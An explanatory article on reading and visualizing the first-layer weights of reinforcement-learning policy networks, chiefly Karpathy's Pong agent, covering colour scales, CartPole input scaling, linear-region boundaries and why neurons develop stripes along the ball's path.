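# Interpreting the First-Layer Neurons of Reinforcement-Learning Policy Networks

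## What a policy network's first layer computes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation (in a video game, the current screen), takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its rule for turning observations into actions is its policy, and a recorded run of the agent in its environment is a rollout. A policy network is a neural network that implements the policy by taking in an observation and outputting a probability for each action. People can usually measure how well such a network performs long before they can explain how it works. The first layer is a partial exception because its weights apply directly to the observation, so people can visualize them.

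The Atari game Pong is a convenient case. The agent controls one of two paddles that bat a ball back and forth. The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 otherwise. An episode ends when one side reaches 21 points, so at most 41 of its thousands of frames have a nonzero reward.

Older methods stored a policy as a table with one entry per situation. Such a table would be far too large for Pong. Phon-Amnuaisuk (2018), in *Learning to Play Pong using Policy Gradient Learning*, counts 2^6400 possible screens, even after shrinking the picture to 80 × 80 pixels that are either on or off. A network replaces the table with about a million numbers, but these have to be interpreted, whereas each table entry has a plain meaning.

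### From pixels to a probability

In 2016 Andrej Karpathy published a short Python program that learns Pong from the screen alone. Its network has one hidden layer and fits in two lines:

h = max(0, W₁x)

P(UP) = sigmoid(W₂h), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the observation, a list of 6,400 numbers. W₁ is a grid of weights with 200 rows, one per first-layer neuron, and 6,400 columns, one per input. Each neuron multiplies every input by the corresponding weight and adds up the products to get its pre-activation. The max(0, …) step is a nonlinearity called ReLU, which leaves a positive pre-activation unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A neuron "fires" when its pre-activation is above zero. W₂ holds 200 output weights, one per neuron, and the sigmoid converts the weighted sum of the neurons' outputs into a probability between 0 and 1. The agent moves UP with that probability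 and DOWN otherwise. The network has 1,280,200 weights, all but 200 of them in the first layer.

To produce the input x, the program crops the screen, keeps every second pixel in each direction, blanks the background and sets everything that remains (the ball and both paddles) to 1. It then subtracts the previous image from the current one. In the resulting difference frame, a pixel is +1 where an object has just arrived, −1 where one has just left, and 0 where nothing changed. A neuron's pre-activation is therefore the sum of its weights at the +1 pixels minus the sum of its weights at the −1 pixels. If the weights under the ball's new position add up to 0.3 and those under its old position to −0.2, the ball contributes 0.5. Moving paddles also contribute, but only a little, because when a paddle shifts by a single pixel, its middle cancels out and only its two ends appear in the difference.

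A paddle at rest therefore does not appear in the input, and because the network has no memory, it has no information at that step about where the paddle is. Karpathy also left out biases, the constants that most networks add to each neuron's sum. When nothing on the screen moves, every input is zero, no neuron fires, and P(UP) is exactly one half. The program also feeds in an all-zero input at the start of each episode, so the first action is equally likely to be up or down.

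Phon-Amnuaisuk's policy network has the same ReLU layer on difference frames followed by a sigmoid, but it has three outputs (up, down and still), so each neuron has three output weights instead of one. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) gives the general form, with any number of ReLU layers in a row, each with its biases, and a policy that always takes the action with the largest output. In such a network, a neuron affects play only if it changes which output is largest. Because Karpathy's policy draws its action at random, any change a neuron makes to the output shifts the odds at least slightly.

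### The output is a log-odds

Karpathy's code stores the sum W₂h under the name "logp", for log probability. The name is wrong. A log probability can never be greater than zero, and W₂h can take any value. Solving the sigmoid equation for its input gives

W₂h = ln( P(UP) / P(DOWN) ),

which is the log-odds of UP. The slip does no harm to the program, which computes the right thing, but it would mislead anyone trying to say what a neuron does.

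This is because each neuron adds its activity times its output weight to the log-odds of UP, and the sum of the 200 contributions determines the probability. ReLU keeps activity from falling below zero, so a neuron with a positive output weight can only push towards UP, and one with a negative output weight only towards DOWN. A contribution of +1 always multiplies the odds of UP by about 2.7, but its effect on the probability depends on the other neurons' contributions. It raises P(UP) from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.95 only to 0.98. The same neuron, equally active, may therefore determine the move in one frame and have little effect in another.

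### Why the first layer is the readable one

Counting from zero, the weight in column 3,250 of any row of W₁ multiplies the pixel at row 40, column 50 of the shrunken screen, in every frame of every game. This correspondence does not have to be inferred from the network's behaviour. A weight between two hidden layers multiplies another neuron's output, so one can't interpret it without knowing what that neuron responds to.

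Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, make the same point about AlexNet, an image classifier. Its designers published pictures of the 96 blocks of weights in its first layer, each 11 × 11 pixels. They could draw the blocks in colour because the three input channels were red, green and blue. In the hidden layers the channels no longer have a known meaning, and the nonlinearities in between can make such pictures misleading. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues write that drawing weights as pictures makes sense for linear models but is not very informative for most networks unless they were designed for it.

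That warning seems fair, and Karpathy's network is about as favourable a case as possible because it has only one hidden layer. Every weight connects a hidden neuron to either a pixel or the action, so at least one end of each weight has a known meaning.

How easily first-layer weights can be interpreted also depends on how the input is encoded. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) studies networks that play simple games on a 10 × 10 grid, with separate input channels for the agent, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Each first-layer weight therefore corresponds to a known cell and a known kind of object. In Karpathy's Pong network, a weight corresponds only to a known pixel, because the ball and both paddles are all encoded as 1s.

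Networks at the other end take the Atari console's memory as input, read as a list of bytes. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, received the raw weights of four such networks and had to name the game each one played, without tools or a list of candidates. It succeeded by the experiment's own criterion on three of the four, naming Pong in all five attempts. The correct answers drew on the few bytes with outsized weights and on which actions the output layer distinguished. Each of these weights belonged to a known byte, just as each weight in the Pong network that takes pixels belongs to a known pixel. But bytes of memory have no spatial layout, so their weights form no picture, and one must already know the game to know what a given byte stores. The paper classes finding the heavily weighted bytes as weight reading and naming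 them as recall.

Even when the inputs are pixels, a neuron's weights form a picture only when the reader arranges them by the pixels' positions on the screen. Karpathy's first layer connects every neuron to every input and has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. If someone scrambled the pixels the same way in every frame, the agent could learn exactly as well as before, but its weight rows would look like static until the pixels were put back in order.

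### How training sets the weights

Karpathy's program starts with random weights, with a typical size of about 0.0125 in the first layer, and improves them by a method called policy gradients. The agent plays, and the program records each observation, the move that the agent drew and the points that followed. It then makes the moves that preceded a good outcome more likely in similar situations and the moves that preceded a bad one less likely. In symbols, as Phon-Amnuaisuk writes it, each weight w changes by

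Δw = α · ∇ log π(a|s) · (R − b).

The gradient term is the direction that makes the chosen action, a, more probable in situation s. R is the reward that followed, b is an average reward for comparison, and α sets the size of the step. Suppose P(UP) was 0.3, and the agent moved up and won the point. The update raises the log-odds of UP by adjusting the output weights and the rows of W₁, with a strength proportional to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. After a lost point, the adjustment normally has the opposite sign.

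The method assigns credit crudely. A good return early in a rally counts as a mistake if the agent later misses the ball, and only averaging over thousands of rallies separates good moves from bad ones. A discount factor limits how far back the credit reaches. Karpathy set it to 0.99 per frame, so a move made 20 frames before the point still gets 82% of the credit. Phon-Amnuaisuk set it to 0.9, which leaves 12%. The two agents learned the same game, but their training gave very different credit to earlier moves, which is one reason not to expect their neurons to match.

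Weight decay and pruning also affect how legible the weights are. Weight decay, or L2 regularisation, is a penalty on squared weights that pulls each weight towards zero during training. Pruning sets chosen weights permanently to zero. Karpathy's program uses neither. Its "decay_rate" setting of 0.99 belongs to RMSProp, the rule that turns gradients into steps, but is easy to mistake for weight decay. RMSProp divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size, so that weights with small and large gradients move at comparable speeds. The decay rate controls how quickly old gradients drop out of that average.

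### The agent behind the pictures

Karpathy trained his agent for about 8,000 episodes over three nights on a laptop, updating the weights every ten episodes, or about 800 times in all. He reported that the finished agent was slightly better than the game's built-in opponent, but he gave no win rate. He had not tuned the settings much.

This is a thin record, and other people's attempts suggest that the outcome depends on the details. A commenter on Karpathy's code ran it with a learning rate ten times higher and reported that the agent was still losing after 12,000 episodes, with an average score of −5 on a scale from −21 to +21. Phon-Amnuaisuk's one-hidden-layer networks, with 100 to 400 neurons, needed roughly 20,000 episodes and at least 40 hours of computing to match or beat the built-in player. So the best-known weight pictures, in which several neurons show stripes along the path of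 the ball, come from one run of an agent that won only narrowly. A stronger agent or a second run might not produce the same neurons.

Each of the 200 neurons fires on any frame in which its weights at the arrivals add up to more than its weights at the departures. This condition is exact but not very helpful, because an enormous number of conceivable frames meet it and the agent encounters only a tiny fraction of them in play. The sign of a neuron's output weight gives the direction in which it pushes the action, but how much the push matters depends on how strongly the neuron fires in real games and on what the other 199 contribute at the time. A row of weights that looks like a ball detector may belong to a neuron that almost never fires, or whose effect other neurons cancel, and checking this requires running the agent.

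## Turning the weights into pictures and tables

The way a weight row is drawn affects what people see in it, including whether it looks like a ball detector. The right layout depends on the input. When pixels feed a fully connected layer, each neuron gets one picture. A convolutional unit gets a strip of small tiles, and a neuron that receives named quantities, such as a cart's speed, gets a row in a table.

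### Pixels into a fully connected layer

The 6,400 weights in each row of Karpathy's W₁ follow the order in which his program unrolled the screen, line by line from the top and left to right within each line. Cutting the row into 80 pieces of 80 weights and stacking them restores the screen's layout. In numpy, the Python library the program uses, W1[i].reshape(80, 80) does this. Karpathy then drew positive weights in white and negative weights in black.

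The reader has to fill the grid in the same order. Filling it column by column flips the picture along its diagonal, which is easy to notice because the paddles end up at the top and bottom. If the screen isn't square, the reader can also make a worse mistake by swapping its two dimensions. Neuwirth and Riley (2021), in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, built their own version of Pong with an input of 80 × 96 pixels. Swapping those numbers shifts each successive pixel of a vertical edge 16 columns sideways, so the edge of a paddle becomes slanted rows of dots that someone could easily mistake for the path of a ball.

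Black and white pixels in a weight picture mark equally strong weights, and grey pixels mark inputs that the neuron ignores. Phon-Amnuaisuk writes that the brighter a pixel in his weight pictures, the more it contributes to the neuron's activity. With difference frames, this is true only where an object has just arrived. Where an object has just left, a bright pixel lowers the neuron's sum and a dark pixel raises it.

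### Convolutional kernels

A convolutional layer applies the same small block of weights, the kernel, at every position in the image, so a picture of a kernel shows a pattern but not where it occurs in the image. *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2018) collects agents from seven learning algorithms, all with 8 × 8 kernels in the first layer. Their input is the four most recent frames, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels. Each unit has a separate 8 × 8 block of weights for each frame, or 256 weights in all, and the obvious way to draw them is as a row of four tiles from the oldest frame to the newest.

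The four tiles should share a colour scale, since differences in strength between frames are part of what the unit computes. For example, Such and colleagues often found weaker weights on the older frames, and scaling each tile separately would hide this difference.

Two software details can make the strip misleading. TensorFlow stores a kernel's height and width before its frames and PyTorch stores them after, so a reshape written for one library mixes up the frames in the other. Many plotting programs also blur small images when they enlarge them, which can turn a few unrelated weights into a smooth streak. Drawing each weight as a square of one solid color avoids the blurring.

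### The colour scale

A safe rule for turning a weight w into a grey level between 0 (black) and 255 (white) is

grey = 127.5 × (1 + w/m),

where m is the weight size that gets full white or full black. Anything beyond m stays at the end of the scale, and a weight of zero is always mid-grey.

Many pictures use a different rule. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), which tries to predict from an agent's weights how well the agent will generalise, rescales the weights to run from 0 to 1 and then assigns grey levels from 0 to 255. If the smallest weight becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, as is usual, the grey level for a weight of zero depends on those two weights. For weights between −0.02 and 0.10, zero gets grey level 42 and looks almost black. A reader who takes dark to mean negative would see strong inhibition at pixels that have no effect on the neuron. The scaling did no harm in that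 paper because the picture was only an illustration and the prediction network received the numbers directly.

Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, set a third of a network's weights to zero to see whether the network would recover. Those weights form a black band in their picture, which would have been grey if the scale had put zero at mid-grey.

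The value of m can be the same for all neurons or different for each. Suppose the strongest weights in a trained network reach 0.2, but one neuron still has weights of about 0.0125, the typical starting size in Karpathy's program. On a shared scale with m = 0.2, that neuron's typical weight is only 8 levels from mid-grey, so its tile looks blank. On its own scale, m is the largest of its 6,400 random weights, nearly four times the typical one. A typical weight is then more than 30 levels from mid-grey, and the tile looks like static. Separate scales make faint patterns within a neuron easier to find, but they also make a neuron that learned almost nothing look as busy as one that learned a lot.

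A single extreme weight can also wash out a tile. If one weight is 0.5 and the rest are below 0.05, all the rest fall within 13 levels of mid-grey. Setting m at the 99th percentile of the weight sizes fixes this, but it makes the row's 64 strongest weights look equally strong. The caption should always give m, because readers can't compare two pictures without it.

### Which neurons to show, and in what order

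Karpathy showed 40 of his 200 neurons and did not explain how he chose them, which matters for any claim about how common a pattern is. If 8 of the 200 had clear stripes, a random sample of 40 would include one or two of them on average, while a hand-picked set could include all 8. Phon-Amnuaisuk's figure is a better guide to frequency because its 72 tiles, 8 from before training and 64 from after, come from randomly chosen neurons. But he doesn't count the neurons that show the pattern either, and he cites two of the eight rows from after training as examples.

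There is little reason to show only some of the neurons in a network of this size, because tiles for all 200 fit on an ordinary monitor. The tiles are 80 × 80 pixels each, so arranging them 20 across and 10 down makes an image of 1,600 × 800 pixels.

One useful way to order the tiles is by the norm of each neuron's weight row (the square root of the sum of its squared weights) times the absolute value of its output weight. The norm alone can mislead, because a neuron with a norm of 3 and an output weight of 0.1 scores 0.3, while one with a norm of 1 and an output weight of 0.8 scores 0.8 and probably matters more to the action. Doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weight also doubles the norm, but changes neither the policy nor the product. The product is still a rough guide, because the norm includes weights on pixels that never change during play.

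When a policy chooses among several actions, the differences between a neuron's output weights matter more than their sizes, because raising every action's score by the same amount favours none of them. In deeper networks, a first-layer neuron doesn't connect directly to the outputs, so the norm of its outgoing weights has to serve as a cruder substitute.

### Untrained weights for comparison

People see streaks in random noise, so it helps to include a few untrained tiles for comparison. Phon-Amnuaisuk's top row shows untrained weights, and he reports no obvious pattern in it. For each network they trained, Such and colleagues released a copy saved before training, so that others can study how the weights moved from their random starting values. Subtracting the starting weights from the final ones shows only the change, but this requires the actual starting weights of that run. A fresh random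 draw is enough for a side-by-side comparison.

An untrained network used as a control can still show structure in its hidden activity. *Analyzing the Hidden Activations of Deep Policy Networks* (2021) plots the hidden activity of policies that control an agent picking up an object. Some policies received images, and others received compressed codes computed from the images. With codes as input, a network with random weights showed about as much structure as the trained one, but with images it did not. Activity can get structure from the inputs even when the weights are random. Freshly drawn weights have no such source of structure, so any pattern that a reader sees in them is due to chance.

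### Why the picture has spatial order at all

Karpathy remarked that a person would probably fail at Pong if its pixels were shuffled the same way in every frame, but that the shuffle would not affect his fully connected policy. This is because of how the network computes and learns.

Suppose a second agent receives the shuffled pixels and starts with an ordinary agent's weights, rearranged to match. Each of its pre-activations adds up the same products in a different order, so both agents assign the same probability to UP. During training, the gradient for the weight between pixel j and neuron i is the error signal at neuron i times the value of pixel j, so the gradients are rearranged in the same way. RMSProp adjusts each weight separately, regardless of its position. If both agents also get the same random draws for their actions, they therefore play the same games move for move, apart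 from rounding errors. The starting weights are independent random numbers, so the rearranged set was just as likely to come up as the original.

Nothing in a fully connected layer favours lines, blobs or smooth patches, so a line in one of its rows has to come from the data or from chance. If strong weights lie along a diagonal, this is because the ball passed over those pixels during training and the person drawing the row put the pixels back in their screen positions. A convolutional kernel, by contrast, covers a block of neighbouring pixels, and shuffling the image's pixels would break up the patterns it relies on. A compact shape in a kernel is therefore partly due to the designer's choice of a convolutional layer.

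Shuffling also provides a control for chance. A reader can shuffle the 6,400 weights in a trained row and draw the result beside the original. Both tiles contain the same values, so any line that appears only in the original depends on how the weights are arranged.

The order of the neurons is as arbitrary as the order of the pixels, because swapping two rows of W₁ together with their output weights leaves the policy unchanged. Phon-Amnuaisuk displays the activity of 200 hidden neurons as a 20 × 10 image. Each cell is meaningful, but it doesn't matter which cells are next to each other.

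### Named quantities

Many control tasks give the agent a short list of measurements instead of an image, so a table or bar chart for each neuron works well. Longer lists fit in a grid with one row per input and one column per neuron. Najarro and Risi drew the first layer of a four-legged robot's controller this way, with 28 inputs and 128 neurons. Their networks change their own weights at every time step, so each grid shows the weights at one moment. An ordinary policy network's weights stay fixed while it runs.

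The units of such inputs are the main source of mistakes. In CartPole, a standard test task, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. It observes the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The table gives invented weights for one neuron and an invented standard deviation for each input over a set of rollouts.

| Input | Weight | Spread of the input | Weight × spread |
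|---|---|---|---|
| Cart position (m) | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Cart velocity (m/s) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Pole angle (rad) | 4.0 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Pole angular velocity (rad/s) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

This neuron mostly follows the pole's angular velocity, even though its largest weight is on the angle. The angle varies so little in play that it moves the pre-activation less than any other input does. Measuring the angle in degrees would cut its weight from 4.0 to about 0.07, but the neuron would behave the same way and the product in the last column would still be 0.20.

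The spreads should come from rollouts of the trained agent, because a skilled agent keeps the pole nearly upright and the angle varies much less than it did early in training. The products also don't account for correlations between inputs. If two inputs rise and fall together, their contributions reinforce each other when the weights have the same sign and partly cancel when the signs differ.

Some programs do most of this scaling already. In *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) normalise observations with a running average of everything seen so far, which they describe as common practice. The network's weights then apply to rescaled inputs, so they are already roughly comparable. They may still need correcting, because the running average includes observations from early in training, when the agent performed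 poorly.

### Planes that rollouts cross

Give the neuron in the table a bias of −0.3. It fires when

0.5 × position + 0.6 × velocity + 4.0 × angle + 1.5 × angular velocity > 0.3.

The states where the two sides are equal form a flat boundary in the four-dimensional state space, like a plane in three dimensions. The neuron outputs zero on one side of this boundary, and on the other its output is proportional to the distance from the boundary.

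Suppose the cart stands still at the centre and the pole leans 0.02 rad to the right, falling at 0.1 rad/s. The terms add up to 0.23, so the pre-activation is −0.07 and the neuron is off. The agent now pushes the cart left, which makes the pole fall faster. The cart's velocity becomes −0.2, the pole's angle 0.022 and its angular velocity 0.4. The pre-activation rises to about 0.27 and the neuron fires. On the straight line between the two states, the pre-activation crosses zero about a fifth of the way along.

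The last column of the table also helps to judge how often such crossings happen. If the four inputs varied independently around zero, the pre-activation would have a spread of about 1.05. With a bias of −0.3, the boundary runs close to the middle of the visited states, and rollouts cross it often. With a bias of −5, a neuron with the same weights would almost never fire.

Cohan and colleagues counted these crossings in trained agents. They recorded each neuron as 1 if it was on and 0 if it was off. While the pattern of 1s and 0s stays the same, the network's output is a linear function of the state, so the boundaries divide the state space into linear regions. The researchers then followed rollouts, including the straight lines between successive states, and counted every change of region. In a network with one hidden layer, each change is a neuron switching on or off. In deeper networks,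 the later layers add boundaries that bend where they meet earlier ones.

Cohan and colleagues found that training does little to concentrate boundaries around the states the agent visits most, even though more regions there would allow finer control. They trained 18 network shapes, with 32 to 192 neurons in one to four hidden layers, on four simulated walking and swimming tasks, using five random seeds each. The number of boundary crossings along the finished agent's path rose by only about 50% during training. Paths produced by random actions passed through regions of similar density, and the density depended mainly on how many neurons the network had. They concluded that training mostly fine-tunes the function the network computes near the agent's path, without making it much more complex.

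This suggests that someone reading first-layer weights can tell little about what the agent learned from the number of boundaries near its path. It's more useful to know where the boundaries lie and how each neuron affects the action when it fires. The evidence is limited, though. None of the tasks used pixels, the four main ones involve repetitive movement, and the counts combine all layers. A lunar-landing task gave similar results, but networks trained to imitate a finished agent did not show the same rise.

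### Diagrams of live networks

Another way to display a network is to draw each neuron as a circle and each weight as a line. Neuwirth and Riley did this for a public exhibit in which visitors could play Pong against the agent. As the game runs, neurons whose activity exceeds a threshold turn red, and so do the lines from active neurons and nonzero pixels. The output circles turn a stronger red as their activation grows, and each has a label and a percentage. With an 80 × 96 input and 200 hidden neurons, the first layer alone would need about 1.5 million lines, so the program never draws weights below a second threshold. Neuwirth and Riley don't report the value of either threshold. They also tested only fairly small networks, so that the display could show the whole agent.

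The cutoff for weights can hide why a neuron fires. Suppose the program draws only weights above 0.05, and the ball changes eight pixels whose weights each add 0.04 to the sum. Together they add 0.32, which may be enough to activate the neuron, but the program would draw no line to it. The cutoff for activity can also hide a weakly active neuron with a large output weight. As far as the paper describes, active lines are red whether the weight is positive or negative, so viewers can't tell whether a line raises or lowers the sum.

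Such a display is good for showing how the network's input changes, including gaps in the input that a static picture of the weights does not reveal. Neuwirth and Riley's game advanced in much finer time steps than Atari's, so a slow ball sometimes occupied the same pixels in two consecutive frames. Subtracting one frame from the other then erased the ball, leaving the agent with no information about where it was. Neuwirth and Riley fixed this by skipping several frames between the agent's decisions.

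*REVEAL-IT* (Ao, Khan and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar diagram for agents that learn simulated household tasks, but its lines show how much the weights changed during training, with thicker lines for larger changes. The method records only the size of a change, so a thick line could be a connection that training built up or one that it removed. The part of the agent that makes decisions has four layers of 64 neurons, and the main figure shows eight connected neurons with the largest changes, about 3% of the total. A second neural network, the explainer, selects which changes to highlight.

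Ao and colleagues report that, as training goes on, the neurons with large changes increasingly overlap with those that are active when the agent is tested. They take this as a sign that the explainer has captured how training relates to performance. The evidence is weak, because the explainer was trained with the active neurons as the correct answers, which would produce some overlap anyway. ReLU also adds to the overlap, because a neuron that stays off for a given input passes back no gradient, so its incoming weights can change only through inputs on which it fires. When the method chose their training tasks, agents completed 80% of their tasks, compared with 4% for a standard algorithm. This supports the choice of tasks, but it doesn't show that someone looking at the eight neurons would learn how the agent works.

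## Reading neurons tuned to the path of a moving object

Several of the 40 weight pictures that Karpathy published show a line of strong weights along a path the ball could take across the screen. White (positive) and black (negative) weights alternate along the line. The pictures are also speckled with noise, which Karpathy assumed L2 regularisation would have reduced.

Karpathy read these neurons as tuned to particular paths. Since the ball can only be in one place at a time, one neuron can respond to it at many positions along a line. He expected the neuron's activity to rise and fall like a sine wave as the ball travels, with the ReLU cutting off the lower half, so that the neuron fires only at separate points along the path. This is a conjecture based on a picture of the weights, and he published no recording of a neuron's activity during play.

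Simple arithmetic makes it plausible that neurons are shared between positions. If each of the 200 neurons responded to a single pixel, together they would cover 3% of the 6,400 pixels. A line across the whole screen passes through about 80 pixels, so if each neuron fires at half the pixels on such a line, the 200 neurons have 8,000 firing positions in total, or slightly more than one per pixel on average.

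### The response to a moving ball

If the ball is a single pixel and nothing else moves, the neuron's pre-activation on a difference frame is

z = w(new position) − w(old position).

The neuron therefore responds to the change in weight between one ball position and the next. The table shows this change for three patterns, using the weights at the ball's positions in five successive frames.

| Weights along the path | Pre-activations | After ReLU | After ReLU, ball going the other way |
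|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −1, 1, −1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

A solid white line is probably what most people would draw if someone asked them for a ball detector, but on difference frames it gives no response while the ball is on it. The neuron fires once, at 0.5, when the ball arrives on the line from pixels with zero weight. After that, each arrival cancels the departure before it. (For the same reason, adding a constant to every weight would not change the response to the ball.)

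Because the weights alternate, the neuron fires each time the ball steps from a black point to a white one and doesn't fire on the steps between, as Karpathy described. This happens in both directions of travel, so the neuron's firing doesn't show whether the ball is approaching the agent or moving away.

The steady ramp distinguishes the two directions, but it responds weakly. Over a whole path, the pre-activations add up to the last weight minus the first, because every weight in between is added once and subtracted once. If weights are limited to between −0.5 and 0.5 and the ball takes 20 steps, a ramp from −0.5 to 0.5 gives 0.05 per step, or 1 in total. Stripes with the same limit give 1 on every second step, or 10 in total. With the same output weight, a neuron with stripes can therefore affect the action ten times as much as one with a ramp.

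A repeating pattern of weights cannot produce both the strong response of stripes and the ramp's larger response to one direction. Over a full cycle, the weights rise by as much as they fall, and reversing the ball's direction turns each rise into a fall. The neuron's total output per cycle is therefore the same in both directions, though the timing can differ.

Balls that only cross the line also activate the neuron. A ball that lands on a white point for one frame gives 0.5 when it arrives. One that lands on a black point gives −0.5 when it arrives, which the ReLU sets to zero, and then 0.5 when it leaves. Karpathy's network has no biases that could act as a threshold, so nothing filters out these weaker responses. A ball moving along the line, by contrast, makes the neuron fire repeatedly and at twice the strength.

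### Stripe spacing and ball speed

The alternating row of the table assumed that each step carries the ball exactly from one stripe to the next. In general, the response depends on how far the ball moves between frames compared with the spacing of the stripes. Let the weights along the path follow a smooth wave, w(s) = a cos(2πs/L), where s is the distance along the path, a is the largest weight and L is the length of one full cycle, a white stripe plus a black one. For a ball that has just moved v pixels to reach s,

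z = a cos(2πs/L) − a cos(2π(s − v)/L) = −2a sin(πv/L) · sin(2π(s − v/2)/L).

The last factor is the wave that Karpathy predicted. The factor in front of it sets the wave's size, which is 2a|sin(πv/L)|. The size is largest when L = 2v, where the ball moves from a white stripe to the next black one in one step. It is zero when L = v, because the ball then moves from one white stripe to the next, and its arrival and departure cancel. With a = 0.5 and a cycle of 8 pixels, the sizes are as follows.

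| Ball's step v (pixels) | Size of the wave | Pattern repeats every |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 8 frames |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 frames |
| 4 | 1.00 | 2 frames |
| 6 | 0.71 | 4 frames |
| 8 | 0 | no response |

Steps of 2 and 6 pixels give waves of the same size and period because three quarters of a cycle forward looks like one quarter back. Wagon wheels in old films seem to turn backwards for the same reason. A ball that doesn't move also gives zero, which is the vanishing-ball problem that Neuwirth and Riley had to fix in their version of Pong.

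The sizes in the table are the largest the neuron can reach. At a step of 4 pixels, the ball always lands at the same two points of the cycle. If these are the centres of the stripes, the neuron alternates between 0 and 1. If they are the grey points halfway between white and black, the weights there are zero and the neuron stays at 0. A second neuron with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle would respond to balls that land on the grey points. Stripes with sharp edges mostly avoid the problem, because a step of half a cycle takes the ball from one colour to the other wherever it starts.

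All of this follows from the architecture and the way the program encodes its input. It also implies that the stripes should be about as wide as the distance the ball moves between observations. Measuring both would take only one saved network and a few recorded games, but there appears to be no published test.

### The real ball and the frame skip

The ball in Atari Pong is larger than one pixel. In the source code of JAXAtari, a reimplementation of Atari games, it is 2 pixels wide and 4 tall on the full screen. If the original has the same dimensions, keeping every second pixel leaves a ball 1 pixel wide and 2 tall in the network's input. When the ball moves at least one column between frames, its old and new positions don't overlap, so it enters two pixels and leaves two others. The neuron's response is then up to twice as strong as for a one-pixel ball.

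When a ball covers several pixels along its path, the weights under all of them are summed. For b pixels in a row, this multiplies the size of the wave by |sin(πb/L) / sin(π/L)|. With a cycle of L = 8 pixels, the factor is 1.8 for two pixels and 2.4 for three, but zero for eight, because the ball then always covers equal amounts of white and black stripe, whose weights cancel. Stripes narrower than the ball are therefore of little use. If a wide ball moves less than its own length between frames, its middle also cancels, and only its front and back edges remain in the difference frame.

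Neuwirth and Riley's experiments suggest that an object's size affects learning, at least in their game. They increased the ball's diameter from 2 to 6 screen pixels (the caption of their graph says 8) and left everything else the same. The new agent beat all their others and played well enough to compete with people. Halving the image leaves the larger ball three pixels across instead of one. A neuron with an 8-pixel cycle and stripes at least as wide as the ball responds about seven times as strongly to the three-by-three-pixel ball as to the one-pixel ball. This stronger response fits their guess that a more visible ball would help, but they compared only scores and published no images of either agent's weights.

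The distance the ball moves between observations also varies. Karpathy's program loads Pong-v0, a version of the game that the Farama Foundation's documentation page *Pong* lists with a frame skip of (2, 5). Each action therefore lasts 2, 3 or 4 frames, and according to the Farama Foundation's *Environments*, the number is chosen at random on every step, with equal chances. The network gets an observation only at the end of each step, so a ball at constant speed can move twice as far between one pair of observations as between another.

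Stripes still work when the skip varies. If one stripe is as wide as the distance the ball covers in 3 frames, the wave is largest for a skip of 3 and only 13% smaller for a skip of 2 or 4. The ball no longer alternates regularly between black and white, though, since two short steps in a row can leave it on the same stripe. The neuron still fires when the ball steps from black to white, but this may happen two or three frames after the last time.

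Changes in the ball's own speed are more disruptive. In JAXAtari's version, hitting the ball with the paddle moving at full speed adds one pixel per frame to the ball's horizontal speed, which can double it from its starting value of one. If the speed along the path doubles, a skip of 3 moves the ball exactly one full cycle of the stripes described above, and the neuron stops responding on those steps. An agent handling both speeds would need stripes of different widths, probably in different neurons. JAXAtari's speeds may not match the Atari game's, so this is only an illustration.

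### Why training might produce stripes

That stripes give a strong response doesn't explain how training arrives at them. The update rule in Karpathy's program suggests a reason. On a frame where the neuron fires, the contribution to each of its input weights is proportional to

A · (y − p) · u · x.

Here, A measures how much better or worse than average the outcome was, y is 1 if the agent moved UP and 0 if it moved DOWN, p is P(UP), u is the neuron's output weight, and x is the pixel's value. A frame where the neuron is inactive contributes zero because the ReLU blocks the gradient.

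Every input weight of a neuron shares the first three factors, and only x differs between pixels. When the product of those three factors is positive, the update adds some amount δ to the weight at the ball's new position, where x is +1, and subtracts δ from the weight at its old position, where x is −1. This raises the pre-activation for that frame by 2δ. It also lowers the pre-activation for the next frame by δ, because the ball's new position in this frame is its old position in the next, and lowers it by δ for the previous frame, where the ball's new position is its old position in this one.

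If four successive ball positions have weights 0, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, the three steps between them give pre-activations of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03, so the neuron fires on all three. If the first and third steps then each get an update with δ = 0.01 and the middle one gets none, the weights become −0.01, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.07, and the weak ramp begins to turn into a stripe pattern. The pre-activations become 0.04, −0.01 and 0.05. The neuron no longer fires on the middle step, so that step produces no updates of its own, while further updates on the neighbouring steps keep lowering its pre-activation.

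The outcome depends on the middle step getting less credit than its neighbours. If all three steps got equal credit, the middle step's gain of 0.02 would cancel the two losses of 0.01, and it would stay at 0.01 while the other two grew. But credit is rarely equal, because the agent draws its moves at random and the sign of y − p changes with the move. Once the neuron's response to a step happens to fall to zero, the ReLU makes it hard for that response to recover.

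The random starting weights also favor alternation. Three independent random numbers can be ordered in six ways, only two of which rise steadily or fall steadily. Even before training, the pre-activation for a one-pixel ball therefore changes sign from one frame to the next with probability 2/3. Over three steps, the pattern on, off, on is five times as likely as on, on, on. Training can then strengthen this weak alternation.

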